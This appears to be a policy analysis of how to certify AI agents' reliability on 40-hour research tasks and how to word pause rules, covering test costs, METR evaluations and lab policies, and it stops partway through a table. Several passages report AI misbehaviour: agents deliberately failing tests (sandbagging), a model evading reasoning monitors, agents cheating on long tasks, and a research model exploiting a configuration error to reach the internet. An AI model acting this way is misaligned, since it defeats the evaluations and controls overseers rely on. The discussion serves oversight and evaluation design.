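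The 82 percent reduction may or may not hold for deaths, because fatal crashes often have different causes from minor ones, such as very high speeds. The national death rate also covers rural roads and highways, while Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets. The cars also ran a series of software versions over those miles.

Evaluating an AI agent takes far fewer trials than this, because 99 percent reliability is a much lower standard than one death in 92 million miles. But agents are harder to grade than cars, because a research agent can fail without anyone knowing, while a serious crash is hard to overlook and usually leaves a police report.

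The more troubling part of this precedent for a pause rule is that Waymo got its evidence by deploying first, starting small and expanding as the record grew. That is a defensible way to introduce taxis. But if a rule requires a pause once agents can reliably do AI research, a developer that gathers the proof from real use will have had agents doing AI research while it gathered that proof.

### Asking the staff

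Developers also survey the people who use their models. Anthropic has a safety threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Its *system cards*, which report a new model's tests, include staff surveys on whether the model has reached that threshold.

In November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 employees who were among its heaviest users of Claude Code about Claude Opus 4.5. None believed the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it as close to a replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. None thought the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months, even with better tools around it.

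The 18 answers of "no" put no bound on the agent's reliability, because each is an employee's judgment, not the result of a task. An agent that completed 60 percent of a junior researcher's tasks and one that completed 90 percent could both get a unanimous "no". If Anthropic had drawn the 18 employees at random, the usual formula would show only that at most 15 percent of such employees would answer "yes".

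Unanimous answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the respondents work at the same company, use the same model and talk to one another, so their opinions may all rest on the same few experiences. They also know that a "yes" could bring stricter safeguards and delay a product. They may still have answered honestly, but an evaluator would not accept trials run under those conditions.

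Personal experience is a poor guide to high reliability. Suppose an employee has given an agent 20 week-long tasks. An agent that is 95 percent reliable has a 36 percent chance of completing all 20, and one that is 99 percent reliable has an 82 percent chance. An employee who has never seen the agent fail cannot tell which of the two they have. A survey of 18 such employees would collect only 18 opinions, although together they would have seen 360 results, enough for a certificate if they had recorded and checked every one.

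Productivity estimates measure reliability even less directly. The 16 employees who assessed Opus 4.6 estimated that it had raised their output by 30 to 700 percent. According to gentic.news, the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview. The same site reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, which is compatible with the fourfold estimate if people catch the failures.

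OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access. Yet in interviews, researchers at the company complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

Staff know things that a log leaves out, such as which tasks they no longer delegate and which failures they discovered weeks later. A survey asking each person to list the last ten tasks they kept from the agent, and why, would help an evaluator estimate the selection bias. Asking staff whether the model could replace a junior colleague mostly collects impressions.

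## How long certification takes and what it costs

A controlled test avoids most of the problems with company logs and staff surveys, but it costs money and takes time. Running the test takes weeks if the tasks already exist. If they don't, building a suite of week-long tasks takes thousands of hours of skilled work.

### Running an evaluation

METR describes how it measures a new model's time horizon:

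1. Staff set up access to the model. For an unreleased model, they also set up access controls and debug any unfamiliar behaviour in its interface. For an open-weight model, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, since many of the tasks are private.
2. They try the model on a small development set, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures caused by the setup.
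3. They launch six independent runs of each task in a separate, larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process.
4. They check whether the model had enough text allowance and look for cheating. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them.
5. They correct the scores and fit the success curve.

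METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to complete its runs. In theory they take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart some of them.

A 299-task certification test has fewer runs, but each one is longer. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a 40-hour task takes it ten hours, and an evaluator with enough computing power could run all 299 at once overnight. A sequential test is slower if the evaluator waits for each result before starting the next run. The 72 straight passes needed to certify 95 percent reliability in Wald's test would then take 720 hours, or 30 days, though running the tasks in batches would shorten this.

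Reviewing the runs could take longer than running them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, so an evaluator has to inspect passes as well as failures. If each review takes two hours, 299 runs would take about 600 hours to review, or a week and a half for ten people.

One to two weeks is short enough to fit between model releases. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases. Its list of recent models without a published horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A pause trigger would need an evaluator funded to test every relevant model.

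### What human timings cost

Someone has to do a task, or estimate it well, to establish that it takes a person 40 hours. METR calls a timed human attempt a *baseline*. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 baselines on their longer tasks, of which 286 were successful, and 249 on tasks of up to 30 seconds. Nearly all of the 2,529 hours spent on baselines went into the longer tasks, at about 4.5 hours per attempt. Only about half of those attempts succeeded, so each successful baseline took an average of nearly nine hours of work, counting the failed attempts.

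*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR staff member, estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of developing the tasks. At $1 million for 3,200 hours, the rate is about $310 an hour. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000 in total.

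### A budget for 40-hour tasks

Certifying 99 percent reliability takes at least 299 different tasks. One human attempt at each would take:

299 × 40 hours = 11,960 hours

That is 299 working weeks, or ten weeks for 30 people working full time. At the hourly rate implied by the METR staff member's estimate, the work would cost about $3.7 million.

Some attempts will fail, and METR calculates task length from successful attempts only. The next table shows the cost of getting one successful timing per task at different human success rates, assuming failed attempts last as long as successful ones. In METR's data, people succeeded in about half of all attempts at the longer tasks, but in only slightly more than one in five attempts at 12-hour tasks.

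| Reliability to certify | Tasks | Every attempt succeeds | Half succeed | One in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 | 560 hours, $175,000 | 1,120 hours, $350,000 | 2,800 hours, $875,000 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 2,360 hours, $740,000 | 4,720 hours, $1.5 million | 11,800 hours, $3.7 million |
| 99 percent | 299 | 11,960 hours, $3.7 million | 23,920 hours, $7.5 million | 59,800 hours, $18.7 million |

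If a specialist needs 80 hours to write each task, build its scoring program and check both, designing 299 tasks would add 23,920 hours, or $7.5 million at the same rate. Computing for the agent would add about $300,000 if each run cost $1,000. The 80 hours and the $1,000 are assumptions, and an evaluator can substitute others.

These budgets are for tests that permit no failures, and a good agent often fails such tests by bad luck. An agent that is 99.5 percent reliable has an 82 percent chance of passing the 1,941-task test, which permits some failures. Having a human attempt each of its tasks once would take 77,640 hours and cost about $24 million.

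A leading AI company could afford any of these sums, and it could reuse the suite for later models if the tasks stayed secret. Finding enough specialists may be harder, because each must be able to spend a full week on an unfamiliar problem in machine learning or software engineering, and the same people would also be in demand for the research itself.

### Cheaper ways to get tasks

An evaluator could estimate most task lengths and time people on a random sample. Timing 30 of the 299 tasks once each would take 1,200 hours and cost about $375,000. That would show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low, though it would not correct each one. Nobody would have shown that the other 269 tasks are possible. A successful human attempt is good evidence that a task is not broken, and a 99 percent certificate is possible only if very few tasks are broken.

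One commenter on the METR staff member's post suggested using real work that needs doing anyway. A company could have an employee and an agent do the same project separately, and timing the employee would add almost no cost. Another commenter suggested using unsolved problems, which would save the cost of inventing tasks. However, nobody knows how long a person would need to solve one, and once someone publishes the solution, later models may have been trained on it.

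The largest saving would come from having AI build the tests, but the evidence so far is discouraging. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November 2026 update useful, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The scoring result is a reason not to let models grade open-ended research without human checks, although grading research may differ from scoring philosophical arguments.

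METR had asked for whole evaluations, but models might still help with parts of the work, such as writing scoring programs or checking a task for faults. If they cut the assumed design time from 80 hours to eight, the total for design and one human attempt would fall from 120 hours per task to 48, a reduction of 60 percent. The human attempt would take 40 of those 48 hours.

AI could also produce many versions of a task from one template at low cost, but 299 tasks from 30 templates could provide far fewer than 299 independent trials. If the model writing the tasks resembles the agent being tested, it may tend to write problems it can solve and miss the kinds of work the agent fails at.

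Long tasks can also come from existing software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Grading is much easier because an evaluator can compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. According to METR, agents can already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. However, a certificate based on such tasks would only cover reimplementing software, and would provide little evidence of how reliably an agent chooses a research direction.

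### Building a suite while agents improve

Horizons lengthen while an evaluator builds a suite. If they double every 3.6 months, the growth over a year is:

2^(12 / 3.6) = 10.1 times

The next table compares this with other estimates of the doubling time. The 131-day and 89-day figures come from METR's January 2026 suite.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (models from 2019 to 2025) | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
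| 131 days (models since 2023) | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 report) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 4.1 times | 17 times |

A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, also put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

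METR's published horizons give a rougher check. METR listed Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026 and reported models at about a work week in November. An increase from 12 to 40 hours in nine months means the horizon doubled every 5.2 months. This probably understates the pace, because METR can publish a result well after a model's release. The comparison also combines two different suites, and "about a work week" is not a precise measurement. The 3.6-month figure is reasonable for planning, but an evaluator should also test the plan with a doubling time of five months.

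Earlier forecasts have tended to predict progress that was too slow. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues had extended the 2019 to 2025 trend and predicted that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

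Agents' horizons can quickly outgrow a test, as METR's own suites show. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite with existing tasks that had passed its quality checks after the original study. On the expanded suite, the 50 percent horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had added to its chart in April 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added that December. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". The next update, with longer tasks, came out almost ten months after the January one. At a 3.6-month doubling time, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 6.5 between the two updates.

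How much this matters depends on the suite's purpose. An evaluator who wants to measure a 50 percent horizon needs tasks that agents often fail, so a suite that takes a year to build must start with tasks much longer than current agents can manage. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicts that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

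An agent must pass nearly every task to be certified as 99 percent reliable. If a policy fixes the task length at 40 hours, a suite of 40-hour tasks becomes more useful for certification as agents improve, provided that the tasks don't leak into training data and still represent the work the certificate covers.

### From 50 to 99 percent

To find how long agents take to get from 50 to 99 percent reliability at the same task length, divide the 50 percent horizon by the 99 percent horizon and count the doublings in that ratio. With a constant hazard, the ratio is 69:

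3.6 months × log2(69) = 3.6 × 6.1 = 22 months

The ratio is larger on METR's logistic curves, so the wait is longer. The next table gives the wait in months, counted from when the 50 percent horizon reaches 40 hours. Its last two rows show when an agent would have about an 80 percent chance of passing each test for 99 percent reliability.

| Milestone on 40-hour tasks | Constant hazard | Shared slope (0.84) | METR's standard fit for Opus 4.6 (0.595) |
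|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent reliable | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 95 percent reliable | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| 99 percent reliable | 22 | 28 | 40 |
| Likely to pass the 1,941-task test | 26 | 33 | 46 |
| Likely to pass the 299-task test | 35 | 45 | 63 |

If the 50 percent horizon reached 40 hours in November 2026, the 99 percent horizon would reach it in September 2028 with a constant hazard, in March 2029 with the shared slope, and in March 2030 with the standard fit. These dates assume that the doubling time and the shape of the curve stay the same. With a doubling time of 5.2 months, the wait for 99 percent would be 32 to 58 months. The wait could be much shorter if AI speeds up AI research, and agents might never reach 99 percent if they keep failing a few percent of tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

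Evaluators may therefore have time to build the test. If they started when agents completed half of all 40-hour tasks and took a year, they would finish at least ten months before agents reached 99 percent on any of the three curves. Over that year, the agents' success rate on these tasks would rise from 50 percent to between 80 and 93 percent.

Because of the same delay, agents would meet a 99 percent threshold long after they had become useful for AI research. A laboratory that checks its agents' work can benefit from them at 50 or 80 percent reliability. Under the constant-hazard model, agents that were 99 percent reliable on 40-hour tasks would also complete half of all tasks that take a person about 2,800 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work. The logistic curves give even longer tasks.

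A small test adds to the delay because an agent that has only just reached 99 percent reliability will almost certainly fail it. Using 1,941 tasks instead of 299 would move the date by which an agent is likely to be certified 10 to 17 months earlier. With one human attempt per task, the larger test would cost about $20 million more, excluding design and computing.

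## What a pause rule should require to be proved

The wording of a pause rule determines who has to pay for long tests and who benefits when there is too little evidence. With only a few dozen week-long tasks, many results won't show whether an agent meets a threshold. These inconclusive results favour the developer if development may continue until someone proves that agents have crossed the threshold, but they lead to a pause if the developer must first prove that agents haven't crossed it.

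### Two rules for the same threshold

Suppose the threshold for a pause is 99 percent reliability on 40-hour tasks. A *certification rule* would require a pause once someone certifies that an agent has reached that level. A *rule-out rule* would require a pause unless the developer rules out that the agent has reached it.

The certification rule requires 299 straight passes, or a longer test that permits some failures. An evaluator with fewer than 299 tasks cannot trigger a pause, however good the agent is. With 299 tasks, an agent that is 99.5 percent reliable fails at least one, and so avoids a pause, 78 percent of the time.

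Under the rule-out rule, the developer may carry on if the agent fails more often than a 99 percent reliable agent plausibly would. Two failures in 20 trials are enough. The chance that a 99 percent reliable agent has at most one failure in 20 is:

0.99^20 + 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 = 0.818 + 0.165 = 0.983

It therefore has two or more failures only 1.7 percent of the time. Two failures would still be enough in a test of up to 35 trials, if the evaluator sets the number of trials in advance.

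The next table compares the rules for a test of 30 independent trials. A missed alarm means the agent meets the threshold but no pause follows. A false alarm means a pause follows even though the agent falls short of the threshold.

| Rule and threshold | Failures in 30 that lead to a pause | Missed alarms, agent exactly at the threshold | Missed alarms, agent with half the permitted failure rate | False alarms, agent with twice the permitted failure rate |
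|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification, 80 percent | 0 to 2 | 96 percent | 59 percent | nearly 0 |
| Certification, 95 percent | none possible | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0 |
| Certification, 99 percent | none possible | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0 |
| Rule-out, 80 percent | 0 to 10 | 2.6 percent | 0.01 percent | 29 percent |
| Rule-out, 95 percent | 0 to 4 | 1.6 percent | 0.1 percent | 82 percent |
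| Rule-out, 99 percent | 0 or 1 | 3.6 percent | 1.0 percent | 88 percent |

With 30 trials, the certification rule can never lead to a pause at a threshold of 95 or 99 percent. The rule-out rule pauses almost every agent that meets the threshold, but also most agents that fall slightly short of it.

How much those false alarms matter depends on how reliable the agent is. At the 99 percent threshold, the last column describes an agent that is 98 percent reliable, and a policymaker who worries about 99 percent may not mind pausing at 98. Less reliable agents trigger far fewer false alarms. The chance of a false alarm is 18 percent for an agent that is 90 percent reliable, 1 percent at 80 percent, and negligible at 50 percent.

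A developer that wants to avoid a false alarm can run more trials. It would need roughly 800 trials to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a 98 percent reliable agent is below 99 percent. The rule-out rule therefore gives the developer a reason to run a large test, whereas under the certification rule it can avoid a pause by not testing at all.

### Failing on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, would defeat the rule-out rule. An agent that could complete all 20 tasks needs to fail only two of them for development to continue. The developer could also cause the failures by giving the agent poor tools or too little time. Either way, the counts would look the same as a weaker agent's.

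A certification rule does not protect against deliberate failures, since one is enough to fail a 299-trial test that allows no failures. But under the rule-out rule, failures are the evidence that development may continue, so the evaluator has to establish why each one happened.

It may be getting harder to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes both findings and worries that sandbagging may have affected the model's scores on biology tests. Neither finding shows that the model failed anything on purpose.

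As a precaution, an evaluator can give the agent the best tools available and let it retry failed tasks with more time. The evaluator can also compare the test results with the company's own logs, because an agent that routinely completes similar work for staff should not fail it in a test. If a failure remains suspicious and the aim is to rule out a level of reliability, the evaluator should count it as a success, as with cheating.

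Honest mistakes in the test also make a capable agent look weak. If 2 percent of tasks are broken, a flawless agent has two or more failures in 20 trials about 6 percent of the time. Related tasks have a similar effect. Suppose the 20 tasks are ten pairs and the agent always gets the same result on both tasks in a pair. A 99 percent reliable agent would then fail both tasks in at least one pair, and so be ruled out, almost 10 percent of the time instead of 1.7 percent. A pause rule should require that the two failures come from unrelated tasks and that a person has shown both tasks are possible.

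The rule also has to limit retesting. If a developer could repeat the 20-trial test ten times and submit the worst result, it would have a 16 percent chance of clearing an agent that is exactly 99 percent reliable.

### Certify before pausing

One reason to require a certificate is that a pause can do harm. A developer that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors, as OpenAI argues in a proposal described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A government that orders a pause on weak evidence may also find it harder to order the next one. A certificate limits the chance of a mistaken pause to 5 percent per test, and outsiders can check the calculation.

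The main objection is that the certificate would come too late. On current trends, agents would reach 99 percent reliability on 40-hour tasks about two to three years after they reach 50 percent. Research could speed up long before then, and there is evidence that it already has.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, probably mostly because of AI. Yet Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. If METR is right, agents that nobody could certify as 99 percent reliable on week-long research have already roughly doubled the pace of progress. A policy meant to prevent that acceleration would have failed if it had required such certification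 before taking effect.

### Pause unless the developer rules it out

A rule-out test is cheap while agents are weak. Twenty 40-hour tasks, with one human attempt at each, would take 800 hours and cost about $250,000 at the rate used for the earlier budgets. An agent that completes half of these tasks is almost certain to fail at least twice, and the developer could then continue without pausing.

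OpenAI has already applied a similar standard to cybersecurity. In 2026 it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a model. It did not wait to be sure that the model had them.

OpenAI has also argued more generally that developers should bear the burden of proof. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational and acknowledges that it is difficult to meet for AI models.

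The later proposal on shared safety checks would require every developer to show adequate safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. It suggests measuring progress partly by *perplexity* (how well a model predicts text), but does not specify what the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass the check. Perplexity is easy to measure precisely, but someone would still have to show how it relates to the ability to do research.

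Both OpenAI proposals require proof that the safeguards work, not proof that the agent is weak. If a pause rule required the same proof, a developer could meet that requirement with an agent of any reliability.

The rule-out rule's main weakness at a 99 percent threshold is that passing it gives little reassurance that research isn't about to accelerate. Two failures in 20 trials are enough to rule out 99 percent, because they put the upper bound on reliability at 98.2 percent. But an agent that is 98.2 percent reliable could still do most of a laboratory's research.

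### Trigger at 50 or 80 percent

A lower reliability threshold is easier to test and leaves a margin before agents become highly reliable. Thirty trials are enough to certify 50 percent reliability if the agent fails no more than ten of them. An agent that is 80 percent reliable would pass this test 97 percent of the time.

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting development when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. Two working months are about 333 hours. If the 50 percent horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that threshold about 11 months later, around October 2027.

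By then, agents would also be much better at week-long tasks. The table shows what a 50 percent horizon of 333 hours would imply under each of the three curves from earlier sections.

| Curve | Success rate on 40-hour tasks | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 92 percent | 4.8 hours |
| Logistic, slope 0.84 | 86 percent | 1.4 hours |
| Logistic, slope 0.595 | 78 percent | 9 minutes |

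The size of the safety margin therefore depends on the curve, and existing data do not show which curve is right. With any of the curves, though, the halt would come before agents were 95 percent reliable on 40-hour tasks.

The proposal also needs to specify how to treat uncertainty in the horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval of the same proportions, the upper end would reach two months when the estimate was only 61 hours, and the lower end would reach it when the estimate was about 750 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a rule that triggers the halt once a two-month horizon can't be ruled out would take effect 13 months before a rule that waits for that horizon to be certified.

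People who doubt the need for a pause can reasonably object that 50 percent reliability is not dangerous in itself, because an agent that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. The case for using this threshold rather than a higher one is that evaluators can measure 50 percent reliability while policymakers still have time to act.

### Measure the speed of research

A pause rule could also measure how fast AI is improving, which is what worries policymakers, rather than task reliability. Such a measure would include the value of unreliable agents whose work people check, and it would not need hundreds of week-long tasks. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for 11 weeks. One human attempt at each of 299 week-long tasks would take nearly 12,000 hours.

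Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI":

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research.
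- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The words "observes or expects" and "plausibly" set a low standard of proof. An honest expectation that progress will double is enough, and the company does not have to certify that it already has. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

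OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

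According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards, and the rating did not require a pause.

The post that proposes the two-month horizon criticises OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which a model can reach, among other ways, by making progress five times as fast as usual for several months. The post estimates that about three years' worth of ordinary progress would accumulate before a model reached the level this way, which is consistent with seven months at that pace (35 months of ordinary progress). It also objects that OpenAI does not define "several months" or a generation of improvement. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators.

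The two companies' figures lead to very different results. Seven months at Anthropic's factor of 2 would contain 14 months of ordinary progress, compared with 35 months at a factor of 5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

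Bot Mutiny reports that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was likely about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The interval includes 2, so we can neither certify that progress has doubled nor rule it out. A certification rule, which requires a pause only if the whole interval is at or above 2, would not have required one, but a rule-out rule, which requires a pause unless the whole interval is below 2, would have. If the interval kept the same proportions, the estimate would have to be at least about 2.5 to certify a doubling and below about 1.4 to rule one out.

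Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. That is a reasonable reading of a policy whose threshold depends on what the company observes or expects. METR's best estimate is about 2, and it attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

A stricter policy might require proof that AI alone has doubled the rate of progress. If the rate rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised it only to 1.72. At that share, progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before for AI alone to have doubled the rate.

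Anthropic's reports show how much the wording matters near the threshold. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

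METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

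The public cannot check most of this because of redactions by Anthropic, which said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

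Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A pause rule that depends on research speed would need an evaluator with a legal right to the data.

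### Why speed is also hard to measure

The estimated acceleration depends on which models the evaluator includes. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

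Estimates of acceleration also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who could see only the released models would have found less acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast an even lower speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

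| Estimate of the rate of progress | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| Estimate before the recent internal models were added | about 1.7 times |

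The choice of capability measure can also change the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress can therefore accelerate because researchers find a better method, even if AI does none of the research. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation.

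An evaluator could instead measure how much AI speeds up individual researchers, but that is a different quantity, and a much larger one in Cotra's analysis. She reasons as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, their rate of improvement must rise by about 2.5 to 3 times for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times.
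2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easier ones. After several months of faster progress, the increase needed may be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to that result. But Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' labour would speed up algorithmic discovery by a factor of only 1.4 and overall progress by about 1.2 to 1.3. A policy that uses the phrase "twice as fast" therefore has to specify whether it refers to researchers' work or to progress in the models.

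Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code was of similar quality and no wordier, all of Kwa's (2026) economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa presented this as his own view and noted that others at METR disagreed.

Controlled trials would normally settle such a question, but METR's have not. In early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. Later trials gave some evidence of a speed-up, but METR (2026) considered the data only very weak evidence of its size because of selection effects. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

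Surveys are cheaper, and METR (2026) calls them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. Their worst flaw is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) originally concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

Even a precise figure would leave open whether progress will keep accelerating once AI automates research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings strongly support the conclusion that AI will soon automate research. He thinks they only moderately support continued acceleration after that, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

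Speed also becomes clear only after the fact. The assessment's main estimate is that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the one year it covered. A speed trigger would be more useful if it relied on the developer's forecasts as well as past results, as Anthropic's policy does with the word "expects". But forecasts are easier to dispute, and a developer would have an interest in making low ones.

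### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI paused work on its models twice in 2026, and neither pause followed a test of task reliability. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

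The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI investigated and fixed the error before resuming. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company had also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

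A developer can pause in response to an incident without estimating a success rate or waiting for hundreds of trials. Monitors detected the September breach as it happened. An incident also gives the developer a definite condition for resuming, because staff can check whether they have closed the gap that allowed it. A reliability trigger has no obvious equivalent, since an agent that has crossed the threshold will not become less capable during a pause. A rule with such a trigger would have to specify what the developer must prove before restarting, such as that its safeguards are effective.

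Incidents are a poor substitute for a capability threshold. A model that speeds up research but stays within its limits would not trigger a pause, and a developer with weak monitoring would detect fewer incidents than a careful one. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart. Its pauses show that a leading developer can halt its most advanced work at short notice, but not that it would do so because its agents had become too reliable.

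### A rule that 30 tasks could support

A workable rule can combine a lower threshold with a burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a policy requires a pause unless the developer rules out 80 percent reliability on 40-hour research tasks. An independent evaluator chooses 30 unrelated tasks and tests the agent once on each. Development continues if the agent fails 11 or more tasks and pauses otherwise.

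| True reliability on 40-hour tasks | Chance that the test leads to a pause |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 60 percent | 29 percent |
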